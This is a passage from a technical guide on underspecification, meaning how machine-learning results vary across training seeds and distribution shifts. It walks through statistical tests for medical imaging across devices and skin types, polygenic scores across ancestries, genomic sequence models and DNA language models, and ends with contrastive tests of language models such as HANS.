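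Testing for disparities between skin types takes more data. An engineer needs about 940 photographs of each type to detect that the gap between two types is 5 points larger in one run than in another, because the noise from both types adds up. Detecting a 5-point gap within a single run takes about 1,000 photographs of each type if accuracy is near 80%, because the two groups contain different patients and the comparison is no longer paired.

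These figures assume one photograph per patient and correct skin-type labels. If a fifth of the photographs in a group actually show another skin type, on which the two runs perform equally well, a 5-point gap shrinks to 4 points and the required number of photographs rises from 470 to 735. At $d$ = 15%, the smallest gap between two runs that can be detected reliably is about 7.5 points with the 207 images of dark skin in DDI, and about 10 points with the 109 type V photographs in the ten-model study.

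## Testing medical image models across devices and image corruptions

Almost any archive contains images of several skin tones, so an engineer can test a model across them by dividing an existing test set. Testing the model on a new device is harder because the archive has no images from it. The engineer has to hold back all the images from one known device during training, collect images from a new one, or imitate a new one by altering existing images. Imitation takes much less work, but it may leave out the differences between devices that affect the model's predictions.

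### How devices change images

Two cameras can produce clearly different images of the same retina, even a minute apart. Their sensors differ in sensitivity to red, green and blue light, and each manufacturer's software then adjusts the colours. *Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) also lists lens characteristics, uneven illumination, field of view and the operator's technique as sources of variation.

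Field of view affects resolution because most networks take images of a fixed size. A photograph with a 45° field covers roughly 13 mm of retina. If engineers shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, the size Alhasson and colleagues used, each pixel covers about 58 micrometres. With a 60° camera, which covers about 17 mm, each pixel would cover about 76 micrometres. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of diabetic eye disease, might be 100 micrometres wide. It would span about 1.7 pixels in the 45° image but only 1.3 in the 60° image, even if the 60° camera had a sharper lens.

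Pathology laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes before scanning them, and the strength and hue of the stain vary between hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) cites earlier work that found that staining was the main source of variation in a widely used collection of lymph node slides.

MRI scanners differ in how thick a slice of the body each image represents. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (Kaşkaya and Şen, 2026) tested models on Nigerian brain scans with slices 3 to 5 mm thick, which the distributors had resampled to a 1 mm grid. Resampling interpolates values between slices but can't restore lost detail, so the files have the same dimensions as the training scans but hold less information. In CT, the software that reconstructs the image from X-ray measurements also affects the image, since a sharper setting brings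 out edges but amplifies noise.

### Holding out a device

To hold out a camera, the clinic removes all of that camera's photographs before training and uses them only for the final score. It doesn't use them to choose settings, decide when to stop training, or calculate the average brightness used to normalize the images. If a patient has photographs from both cameras, they should all go on the same side of the split.

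With five types of camera, the clinic can repeat the experiment five times, leaving out a different camera type each time. This takes five times as much training, but it shows whether the first result was typical of new cameras. The held-out camera's images usually come from different patients, which may explain part of any drop in average accuracy. This matters less when comparing training runs.

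The main limitation is often the size of the test set. If one run is right and the other wrong on 15% of images, the formula used for skin types gives the smallest accuracy gap that a test can reliably detect as about 6.4 percentage points with 287 photographs and about 1.8 points with 3,712.

### The diabetic retinopathy study

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of Inception-V4, the network from their skin study, to detect it in photographs from the United States and from Indian eye hospitals. The copies differed only in the random initialization for fine-tuning. They measured each model's AUC on a standard test set of 3,712 photographs and on another 287 from a camera type absent from training.

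AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set or on most of the individual camera types used in training. To check whether the small number of photographs explained this, the researchers compared the standard deviations on the new camera and the standard test set with a z-test, which divides the difference between them by its standard error. They estimated the standard errors with a jackknife, which recomputes a statistic many times, leaving out a different observation each time. The test gave z = 2.47 (one-sided p = 0.007).

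The p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. Even if all ten models were equally good, chance would make their spread about $\sqrt{3712/287} \approx 3.6$ times larger on the smaller set. A test of whether the two standard deviations are equal could therefore give a low p-value even if the models did not really differ. The paper does not mention a correction for this. A permutation test that shuffled which models were wrong on each of the 287 photographs would be more convincing.

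D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the ten models, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four camera types used in training but markedly different on the fifth, which suggests that the models process the new camera's images differently. This comparison is more informative than the spread in AUC, but the paper shows only one of the 45 possible pairs and does not explain the choice. The curves are also noisy. If the 287 photographs fell evenly into ten probability bins, each bin would hold about 29, and an error bar of two standard errors could extend 19 percentage points either way.

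### Why calibration matters for a referral threshold

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, but a clinic decides whom to refer by comparing each patient's predicted probability of disease with a fixed threshold. Suppose the clinic considers a missed case nine times as harmful as an unnecessary referral. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, the expected harm is $9p$ without a referral and $1-p$ with one. Referral does less expected harm when $9p > 1-p$, or $p > 0.1$, so the threshold is 10%.

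Now suppose that two of the clinic's models are well calibrated on the old camera. On the new one, the first stays calibrated, but the second gives log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, that are too low by 1 for every patient. This doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC is the same for both models and doesn't reveal the error. The second model predicts 8.4% for a patient whose true risk is 20%, which is below the 10% threshold for referral. It would send home patients with a true risk between 10% and 23%, who should be referred.

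Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, found much larger calibration errors in practice. They trained networks on American mammograms to detect breast cancer and tested them on images from three other countries. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates. The best-calibrated network had an error of 0.055 on the American images, while another, Mammo-CLIP, had an error of 0.40 on the images from China.

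The researchers then tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by a constant fitted on familiar images. The constants ranged from 1.38 to 2.11, so scaling moved the probabilities towards 50%. This lowered the error by only 0.01 to 0.05, and in the worst cases the error stayed at 0.30 or higher. Scaling can reduce overconfidence, but correcting the second retinal model requires adding a constant to the log-odds, which scaling can't do.

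A difference in disease rates alone can create such a shift. About 40% of the American mammograms and 70% of the Chinese ones showed cancer. If the images were otherwise alike, the correct log-odds for a Chinese image would be higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) - \log(0.4/0.6) \approx 1.25$. The clinic needs graded images from its own patients to estimate the shift on a new device.

### Pathology slides from an unseen hospital

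Koh and colleagues report one of the widest run-to-run spreads in medical imaging. Their Camelyon17 test uses small patches cut from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model decides whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing scores 50%.

They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on slides from three of the hospitals with ten random seeds. They used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training and tested on the fifth because its slides looked the most different.

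| Patches from | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

Accuracy was about 85% at the fourth hospital and 70% at the fifth, so a clinic that tested only at the fourth would have expected too much at the fifth. Some runs did well at every hospital, but the researchers could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data. They therefore ask others who use this test to report results from ten random seeds instead of the three they require for most of their datasets. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs, the average of three runs has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 2.0 for ten.

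These results don't show underspecification alone, because the ten runs also differed by several points on patches from the training hospitals. The stopping rule may have contributed to these differences, since it selected for accuracy at the fourth hospital and didn't keep the runs equal at the other three. An engineer would first have to discard the weaker runs and then measure the spread among the rest.

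When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, but the standard deviation across runs also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points. Three training methods designed to handle differences between hospitals did no better than ordinary training.

Another dataset in the same benchmark shows the opposite pattern. Its task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, from microscope images taken in separate batches of experiments. Accuracy fell from 35.9% on familiar batches to 29.9% on new ones, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.4 points on both. All three runs lost about the same amount, so the drop seems not to depend on the seed, and retraining with another one would be unlikely to help.

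### Brain tumours on new scanners

The same models can be sensitive to the seed on one part of a task and stable on another. Kaşkaya and Şen compared two ways of outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. In the first, a detector draws a box around the tumour on each slice and another network outlines the tumour inside the box. The second uses a single network without boxes. They trained the detector on 258 patients from the BraTS 2020 collection. The test patients were 24 others from the same collection, 39 from a Spanish hospital and 95 from Nigerian imaging centres.

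Three detectors for the tumour core (the tumour without the surrounding swelling), trained with different seeds but otherwise identical, had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, that differed by at most 0.0098. The table gives the gap in Dice coefficient between the best and worst of three seeds for each method. A perfect outline has a Dice coefficient of 1.

| Test patients | Box method | Method without boxes |
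|---|---|---|
| 24 from the training collection | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 39 from Spain | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 95 from Nigeria | 0.058 | 0.019 |

On the Nigerian scans, which method scored higher depended on the detector's random seed. The box method scored below the other method's 0.696 with one detector, within 0.001 of it with another, and above it with a third. The gap of 0.058 between the best and worst detectors across 95 patients is about what we would see if the best scored around 0.7 on seven or eight tumours that the worst missed completely.

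The seed mattered much less for the whole tumour. The researchers measured how much the pipeline's Dice score fell when it used the detector's boxes instead of perfect ones. On the Nigerian scans, the score fell by 0.091 with one detector seed and 0.076 with the other. This difference of about 0.016 was the largest in any of the three groups, but it was far smaller than the gap of about 0.13 between the two methods. With only two seeds, the true spread could be somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to change the ranking.

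Nine patients whose overall score fell below 0.5 accounted for 60% of the total drop in score on the Nigerian data, while the median patient's score dropped by only 0.016. The nine patients' scans tended to have low contrast, and some were cut off at the edge. Reporting the number of such failures for each training run would give a hospital more information than the average alone.

A software error affected the results more than the seed did. The code was written for scans whose empty background had the value zero, but the Spanish files had a negative background, so one step discarded roughly half of the brain in a typical scan. After the researchers fixed this, the loss caused by the detector on the Spanish scans fell from 0.069 to 0.018. Engineers can check for such errors before blaming a new device by looking at a sample of images exactly as they enter the network.

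### Mammograms and glaucoma photographs

The mammography study by Gabbualoy and colleagues covered five networks with three seeds each. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, which did best on the American images.

| Test images | Number | Detector | Share with cancer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (same source as training) | 714 | Digitized film | 40% | 0.867 |
| China | 1,032 | Digital | 70% | 0.568 |
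| India | 509 | Mixed digital | 23% | 0.547 |
| United Kingdom | 322 | Digitized film | 16% | 0.630 |

The researchers tested four of the five networks abroad, leaving out one that had scored only 0.703 on the American images. Each of the four lost between 0.165 and 0.320. These losses are slightly overstated because the researchers used the same 714 American images to choose the best training epoch and to report the starting score. The British images came from film, like the training images, but ResNet-50 still lost 0.24 on them. The countries also differ in patients, cancer rates and labelling, so the researchers do not attribute the loss to the detector alone.

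The comparisons between networks depended partly on the seed. Mammo-CLIP beat ResNet-50 on the Indian images by about 0.09, but the researchers estimated that 74% of the variation in this difference across the three seeds was beyond what sampling noise would explain. Three seeds give only a rough figure. The researchers first tested significance by pooling the predictions from all three seeds, which counts every patient three times. When they instead tested each seed separately and combined the results, four of nine comparisons remained significant. Even this is a little optimistic, because the combination method assumes independent tests and all three seeds were tested on the same patients.

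Alhasson and colleagues found a similar drop in performance for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They trained and tested six models on four public collections of retinal photographs. The model that did best when trained and tested on the same collection had an average AUC of 0.897 in that setting, but 0.580 when trained on one collection and tested on another. Two of the collections mainly show the area around the optic nerve, while the other two show much more of the retina, so the field of view changed along with the camera and the patients.

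Every experiment used five seeds, but each seed also changed which photographs went into the training and test sets. The spread in results therefore reflects both the random choices in training and the choice of patients. The smallest collection has 101 photographs, about 20 of them for testing, so one photograph changes test accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

### Building a corruption test

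A synthetic corruption test shifts the test data by applying the same artificial fault to every image. ImageNet-C uses faults such as simulated snow, but a test of medical image models should use faults that occur in the clinic and express their severity in units that staff can measure.

| Real fault | How to imitate it | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photograph out of focus | Blur the image | Width of the blur on the retina, in micrometres |
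| Low X-ray dose | Add the noise that fewer photons would cause | Share of the usual dose |
| Thick MRI slices | Average neighbouring slices | Slice thickness, in mm |
| Weak tissue stain | Reduce the amount of each dye | Range of stain strengths across laboratories |

The physics of the device often shows how to imitate a fault. In X-ray images, for example, halving the number of photons increases the relative noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 41%. For stained tissue, let $I/I_0$ be the share of light of one colour that passes through the slide. Then, approximately,

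$$-\log_{10}(I/I_0) = c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the amounts of the two dyes and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are how strongly each absorbs that colour. To imitate a slide with 20% less dye, the engineer multiplies $c_1$ and $c_2$ by 0.8 and recalculates $I$. The empty background, which contains no dye, stays white. Simply shifting the colours would tint the background too, which looks more like a badly adjusted scanner than a weak stain.

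Real images from other sites can show how severe the corruption should be. Kaşkaya and Şen measured how clearly each tumour stood out on FLAIR, a type of MRI scan on which these tumours usually look bright. They divided the difference in median brightness between tumour and normal brain by the interquartile range of brightness in the normal brain. The median ratio was 2.00 for the patients from the training collection, 1.32 for the Nigerian patients and 0.71 for the nine patients with the worst outlines. A test could use 1.32 as a typical level and 0.71 as a severe one.

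The standard "contrast" corruption would not reach either level, because reducing the contrast of the whole scan shrinks the difference and the interquartile range by the same factor, so the measure stays at 2.00. The engineer would have to weaken the tumour's signal relative to the brain or add noise. This is a reason to measure corrupted images before using them, even when the corruption's name matches the fault.

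The engineer also needs a grader to check that the corrupted images still support the original diagnoses, but graders change some of their answers even when they reread clean images. Suppose a grader changes 6% of diagnoses when rereading clean images and 14% when reading corrupted ones. The corruption then accounts for about 8 percentage points of the changes, which is too many if the clinic requires the model's decision to stay the same for 98% of patients. The engineer can lower the severity of the corruption, or remove the images that the grader can no longer read and test separately whether the system asks for a new photograph in those cases.

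When comparing training runs, the engineer should generate the corrupted images once and give the same files to every model. Otherwise, some of the spread between models would come from differences in the random noise in their images.

### Whether corruption tests predict results on a new device

Robustness to artificial faults does not always carry over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite studies of general photographs in which models withstood image corruptions but not a change of dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard collection of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. In mammography, Gabbualoy and colleagues randomly varied the brightness and contrast of their training images. Their networks still failed abroad, although differences in the patients may partly explain this.

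The evidence is better when the artificial change matches the real one. Koh and colleagues cite work in which adding blur during training improved results on photographs with real blur, and another study in which varying the stain colours during training closed the accuracy gap between hospitals on a variant of the Camelyon17 data. Stammel and colleagues' results on chest X-rays fit this pattern. Simple brightness and sharpness changes predicted the effect of a new scanner poorly, while images generated to imitate that scanner predicted it well.

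These studies compare training methods or different networks, but an engineer choosing among runs of one pipeline needs to know whether the runs that do best on corrupted images also do best on the new device. The engineer can score about 20 runs on both tests and calculate the correlation, but sampling noise weakens it. If the measured standard deviation is 2.0 points on each test and the true one is 1.6, then $1.6^2/2.0^2 = 64\%$ of the variance on each test comes from real differences between runs, and even a perfect relationship would give a measured correlation of only about 0.64. With 20 runs, only correlations above about 0.44 are significant at the 5% level, so the engineer would miss a weak relationship and could easily miss a moderate one.

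## Testing genomic predictions across training runs and ancestries

Polygenic scores estimate a trait or disease risk from a person's genetic variants. Other genomic models use the DNA sequence itself to predict how active each gene will be. Pipelines for both can be underspecified. For polygenic scores, a shift occurs when patients' ancestry differs from that of the training data, much as a new camera causes one for the eye clinic.

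### Polygenic scores and linked variants

A genetic variant is a position in the genome where people's DNA differs. Each person has two copies of most of the genome, so a variant can be coded as 0, 1 or 2 copies of one of its versions. To find variants associated with a trait, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which tests a very large number of variants one at a time in a large group of people. A polygenic score combines the associated variants into one number for each person,

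$$S = \sum_j w_j G_j$$

where $G_j$ is the person's number of copies at variant $j$ and $w_j$ is a weight derived from the study.

Many of the variants associated with a trait have no effect on it. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, and a variant with no effect will be associated with the trait if it is close to a causal one. Such a variant is called a tag. Geneticists call the correlation between variants linkage disequilibrium and measure it with $r^2$, the squared correlation between the copy counts of two variants. The $r^2$ for the same two variants can differ greatly between populations, because populations descend from different groups of ancestors and each generation reshuffles the parental chromosomes, breaking up some stretches.

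Suppose a tag has an $r^2$ of 0.9 with the causal variant in the training ancestry and 0.3 in another. If the effect size and the allele frequencies (how common each version is) are the same in both ancestries, the tag keeps 90% of the causal variant's predictive signal in the training ancestry and only 30% in the other.

The loss is larger if the score's predicted values matter, and not just its ranking of people. Let $\beta$ be the effect of each copy of the causal variant, and let $r_1 = \sqrt{0.9}$ and $r_2 = \sqrt{0.3}$ be the correlations in the two populations. If the tag is as common as the causal variant, regression on the training data gives it a weight of $\beta r_1$. The best weight in the other population would be $\beta r_2$, but the score keeps the old one. As a share of what the causal variant itself would achieve, the tag then reduces the squared error by

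$$2r_1r_2 - r_1^2 = 1.04 - 0.90 = 0.14$$

The tag therefore gives only 14% of the improvement. If $r^2$ in the other population were below 0.225, including the tag would make the predictions worse.

Data from the training ancestry often can't show which variant is causal. Association studies usually accept a variant when its p-value is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which requires an estimated effect at least about 5.45 standard errors from zero. If a causal variant's true effect is 5.45 standard errors, a tag with $r^2 = 0.9$ will show a stronger association about 19% of the time, and one with $r^2 = 0.99$ about 39% of the time. With dozens of tags nearby, the chance that at least one shows a stronger association than the causal variant is higher.

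### The 1,000-score study

Researchers commonly deal with linkage disequilibrium by grouping the associated variants into correlated clusters and keeping one representative of each. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested polygenic scores for underspecification by varying these representatives, since a linear score has no random starting weights to vary.

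The trait was intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors measure to assess glaucoma risk. In data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the researchers found 4,054 variants associated with the trait and sorted them into 129 clusters. They built 1,000 scores, each using one variant from every cluster. PLINK, a standard genetics program, chose the variants for one score, and the variants for the other 999 were drawn at random. All the models also included age, sex and body mass index.

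The researchers counted people as British if their genetic profile was close to that of a typical participant who described themselves as British. They fitted the models on 82,309 of these people and tested them on another 9,662 and on 14,898 "non-British" participants. They measured the squared error of each model's predictions divided by the variance of the trait.

On the British test set, all 1,000 models performed about equally well, and PLINK's representatives did slightly better than the random ones. On the "non-British" group, the results varied far more, and PLINK's representatives did no better than the random ones. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the wider spread, because the "non-British" group was about 50% larger than the British test set.

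Accuracy on British data barely predicted accuracy in the other group, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20). At that correlation, an engineer who kept the tenth of the scores that were most accurate on British data would improve accuracy in the other group by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the British results were so close together that sampling noise probably affected their order. But an engineer with only British data would face the same noise when choosing scores.

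The random choices changed the scores more than a new seed changes a typical neural network. D'Amour and colleagues put variants in the same cluster if their $r^2$ with its main representative was at least 0.5, well below the 0.9 in the worked example. Two variants that just meet this limit could be uncorrelated with each other. Some of the random scores may therefore have lost real signal in the British data too, which would explain PLINK's small advantage there. The study shows how far reasonable choices can move the results, but a hospital that always used PLINK's default would get the same score every time.

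### Average loss and variation between scores

Polygenic scores often lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the training group, whichever representative variants the scores use. D'Amour and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this. They also note that more than three quarters of the people in widely used association studies have European ancestry, compared with less than a quarter of the world's population.

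Some of this loss would remain even if every score used the causal variants. A variant with effect $\beta$ accounts for $2p(1-p)\beta^2$ of a trait's variance, where $p$ is the frequency of one of its versions. If that version has a frequency of 30% in the training ancestry and 5% in another, the variant contributes $0.42\beta^2$ in the first and $0.095\beta^2$ in the second, less than a quarter as much. Other variants may be common in the second ancestry but too rare in the training ancestry for the association study to detect.

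The average drop in accuracy across the 1,000 scores therefore measures something different from the spread between them. In the UK Biobank study, adding genetic variants to age, sex and body mass index still generally improved predictions in the "non-British" group. The improvement was smaller than in the British test set and depended heavily on which representatives the score used. Choosing different representatives could help with the dependence on tags, but recovering the rest of the loss would require association data from the other ancestries.

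"Non-British" also covers everyone beyond a fixed genetic distance from the typical British participant, so it mixes people of very different ancestries. A more informative test would divide participants into bands by that distance and report each band's average error and how much the error varies between training runs. If the average error rose steadily with distance while the variation between runs stayed small, the choice of representatives would matter little and the remedy would be more diverse data. Large variation in a band close to the typical British participant would point to unstable tags. Bands with few participants would need a correction for sampling noise, as with skin types.

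### Models that predict gene activity from DNA

Most of the variants that association studies link to complex traits lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome (Kathail and Bajwa, 2024, *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for non-coding variant effect prediction*). Many of them may act by raising or lowering a gene's activity. Sequence-to-activity models are meant to predict such effects. They are trained on laboratory measurements to predict features such as gene expression, the amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene, directly from the DNA sequence.

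To estimate a variant's effect, an engineer gives the model two copies of the same stretch of DNA that differ only at the variant, and subtracts one prediction from the other. This is a contrastive test, which the model passes if its prediction changes in the right direction. In principle it also avoids the problem with tags, since the prediction depends on the DNA around the variant and not on which variants are inherited together in a population.

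However, nearly all these models learn from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence, so their training data includes many different genes but not the differences between people. Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested four of them on the genomes and measured gene expression of 421 people. Within one person, the models predicted fairly well which genes were more active than others. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured expression across 3,259 genes ranged from 0.32 to 0.55. When the models predicted which people express a given gene more, the correlations centred near zero for all four models.

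Simple regression models, fitted separately for each gene on nearby variants, explained much more of the difference between people than the four deep models did, so the genetic signal was detectable. The deep models also disagreed about the direction of the differences. They agreed more on how strong the correlation was for a gene than on whether it was positive or negative. Because they differed in design and training data, the comparison could not show how much of the disagreement came from chance in training.

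### How often replicates disagree about a variant

Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, isolated the effect of the random seed by training five replicates of Basenji2, one of the four models, which takes 131,072 letters of DNA as input. The replicates differed only in starting weights, the sampling of training examples and dropout, and scored about the same on the ordinary test set.

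On stretches of the reference genome not used in training, the median correlation between two replicates' predictions was above 0.9 for every type of measurement. The harder test used expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are variants associated with a gene's activity. The researchers chose eQTLs that statistical analysis had identified as probably causal and checked whether each replicate predicted the right direction of change in the gene's activity.

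| Predicted direction of change | Share of eQTLs |
|---|---|
| All five replicates right | 29% |
| All five replicates wrong | 16% |
| Replicates disagree | 55% |

The 55% includes every eQTL on which at least one of the five replicates disagreed with the others, so it would grow if the researchers trained more replicates. If the five had predicted at random, it would be 94%. Two replicates disagreed on between 22% and 33% of the eQTLs on average, because 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree when the five split 4–1, and 6 of the 10 disagree when they split 3–2.

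Replicates can agree on the activity of whole sequences and still disagree on variants, because a variant's effect is a small difference between two large predictions. Suppose true activity has a standard deviation of 1 across sequences, and each replicate adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.32. The correlation between two replicates would be about 0.91. Now suppose a variant raises activity by 0.05, and a replicate's errors on the sequences with and without the variant have a correlation of 0.98. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels most of the error, but the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.063, which is larger than the effect. Each replicate would get the direction of the effect wrong about 21% of the time, and five replicates would all agree on the direction for only about 30% of such variants.

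The results fit this explanation, as predicted effects tended to be larger for the eQTLs on which the replicates agreed. In another test, Bajwa and colleagues inserted short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise and compared the predicted effects before and after a one-letter mutation to the pattern. For almost every type of measurement, the replicates disagreed more about the effect of the mutation than about the effect of the whole pattern. They also generally disagreed more when the pattern was farther from the start of the gene.

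The 16% on which every replicate was wrong looks more like a structural failure. Some of these may also be errors in the reference answers, because the causal variant is hard to identify among several linked ones.

### Differences between people

The same five replicates predicted gene expression for people in the dataset that Huang and colleagues used. For 2,181 of the 3,259 genes (67%), the correlation between predicted and measured expression was positive for some replicates and negative for others. By the same calculation as for the eQTLs, the sign differed between two replicates for 27% to 40% of the genes on average.

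Some of these reversals mean little. With 421 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so one near zero can easily have either sign. But for many genes, two replicates gave correlations of similar strength and opposite sign. This happens when both replicates rely mostly on the same variant to predict differences between people, but one predicts that it raises expression and the other that it lowers it. Their predictions are then mirror images, so their correlations have opposite signs.

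Bajwa and colleagues found between one and six such driver variants per gene. They compared 100 genes on which the replicates varied most with 100 on which they varied least. For the stable genes, all five replicates often relied on the same drivers. For the unstable genes, a driver was usually specific to one replicate, and replicates that shared a driver disagreed more often about the direction of its effect.

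Differences in model design are unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement that Huang and colleagues saw, because replicates of a single design disagree in much the same way. However, the five replicates scored lower than the original Basenji2, whose training also included mouse data, so the original pipeline might be somewhat more stable.

The training task can greatly affect stability. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* compares networks that decide whether an RNA molecule codes for a protein. The researchers scored every possible one-letter change in 286 RNA sequences and correlated the scores between replicates. For networks trained only to classify the RNA, the median correlation was 0.53 with one design and 0.31 with another. For the most consistent networks that also learned to translate the RNA into protein, it was 0.86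 and 0.90. The extra task seems to rule out many solutions that classification alone permits. Replicates can still agree on wrong predictions, as the eQTL results show.

Predictions can also vary with the choice of training examples. In *Genome annotation across species using deep convolutional neural networks*, researchers trained 30 networks to find the starts of genes, using the same positive examples for every network but a different random selection of negative ones. On chromosome 21, almost all the networks detected the start of one well-studied gene, but the highest and lowest predictions along the region differed widely.

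### DNA language models

DNA language models learn from unlabelled sequences by predicting hidden or upcoming letters, and engineers then fine-tune them for particular tasks. The random seed used in training has had little effect on ordinary benchmark scores. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026) repeated both stages of training with three seeds each. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in points of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions. Every model in the table was pretrained with the paper's method, which drops sequences that the model already predicts well.

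| Model and pretraining data | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, many species | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DNABERT-2, human | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| HyenaDNA, human | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The pretraining column also includes some fine-tuning variation, because the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained copy only once. Its figures are not consistently higher, so the pretraining seed seems to add little variation. With three runs, though, each figure could easily be off by half. Averaging over several tasks also hides variation in individual tasks. The HyenaDNA score averages seven tasks, so if those varied independently, a single task would vary by about 0.9 points.

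Even this small spread can make methods hard to compare. Satter and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary pretraining by up to 1.2 points, with one seed per model. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.7, so the largest of many such differences could reach 1.2 by chance.

Ordinary benchmarks also don't show how well a model predicts the effects of variants. In *DART-Eval* (2024), fine-tuned DNA language models matched ChromBPNet, a model trained from scratch, at predicting which parts of the genome are accessible to regulatory proteins, but did worse at predicting the effects of variants. This compares different models rather than different seeds of one model, but it gives engineers a reason to measure how much seeds differ on variants too.

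The seed mattered more in an experiment with a much larger shift. *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) describes models pretrained on DNA, proteins and seven human languages. Two of them, which differed only in the pretraining seed, were fine-tuned to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing, and their scores on English and French were within 1% of each other. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds and tested whether the models could match DNA sequences with proteins, which the English training did not cover. Only a few seeds gave models that did well on both tasks. An engineer who picked the best of many seeds would need fresh DNA–protein pairs to confirm the result.

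### Using replicates as an ensemble

Combining replicates into an ensemble, for example by majority vote, has helped sequence-to-activity models only a little. When Bajwa and colleagues used gene expression predictions, the vote of the five Basenji2 replicates was marginally better than a single replicate at predicting the direction of eQTL effects in 10 of 13 tissues. When they used DNA accessibility predictions, it was better in only 5. The vote also did not substantially improve predictions of differences between people. Huang and colleagues gained only slightly from averaging their four different models.

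The eQTL results suggest why. A vote can't correct the 16% of variants on which every replicate was wrong. It helps on the 55% where the replicates disagreed only if most of them tend to be right. If they are right about half the time on those variants, the vote is no better than a guess there, and both the vote and a single replicate would get about 56% of all the directions right.

Checking whether replicates agree is more useful for flagging doubtful predictions than for confirming them. When all five Basenji2 replicates predicted the same direction, they were right about 65% of the time. That is better than the estimated 56% overall, but too low to rely on for a single patient. Researchers could use agreement to decide which variants to test first in the laboratory.

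Five replicates also provide limited statistical evidence about any single variant. A two-sided sign test on five seeds can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five agree (*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, 2026). That study used ensembles of ten networks to measure the uncertainty of each prediction, and it includes a check that other teams can copy. The researchers drew smaller groups of networks from the ensemble, ranked the test sequences by how much each group's predictions varied, and measured how well this ranking matched the one from all ten. If five networks gave almost the same ranking as ten, training more would change the ranking little, although all ten could still share the same mistakes.

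## Testing language models with contrastive examples

Engineers can test a language model by changing a word or the word order in its input and comparing the model's answers, much as they test a genomic model with two DNA sequences that differ in one letter. Almost any reader can tell whether the change should affect the answer, so checking the result requires no biopsy or laboratory measurement.

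### The word-overlap shortcut

Many of these tests use natural language inference, in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide how they relate. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, contains crowdsourced sentence pairs from several genres.

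In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs where it does and 261 where it doesn't. A model that always answered "entailment" for these pairs would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a second crude rule about the word "not" would handle those. They judged the remaining exceptions too rare to discourage a model from learning the shortcut.

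They built a test set called HANS to detect models that use it. One kind of pair swaps the subject and the object:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

HANS tests whether a model predicts entailment just because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and this shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. The vocabulary makes every sentence plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment".

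A model that always follows the shortcut gets nearly 100% on the half of the test where the shortcut gives the right answer and nearly 0% on the other half. Its overall accuracy is about 50%, the same as for random guessing, so engineers should report the halves separately. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, it got 0% of the subject–object swaps right.

### Other ways to build contrastive examples

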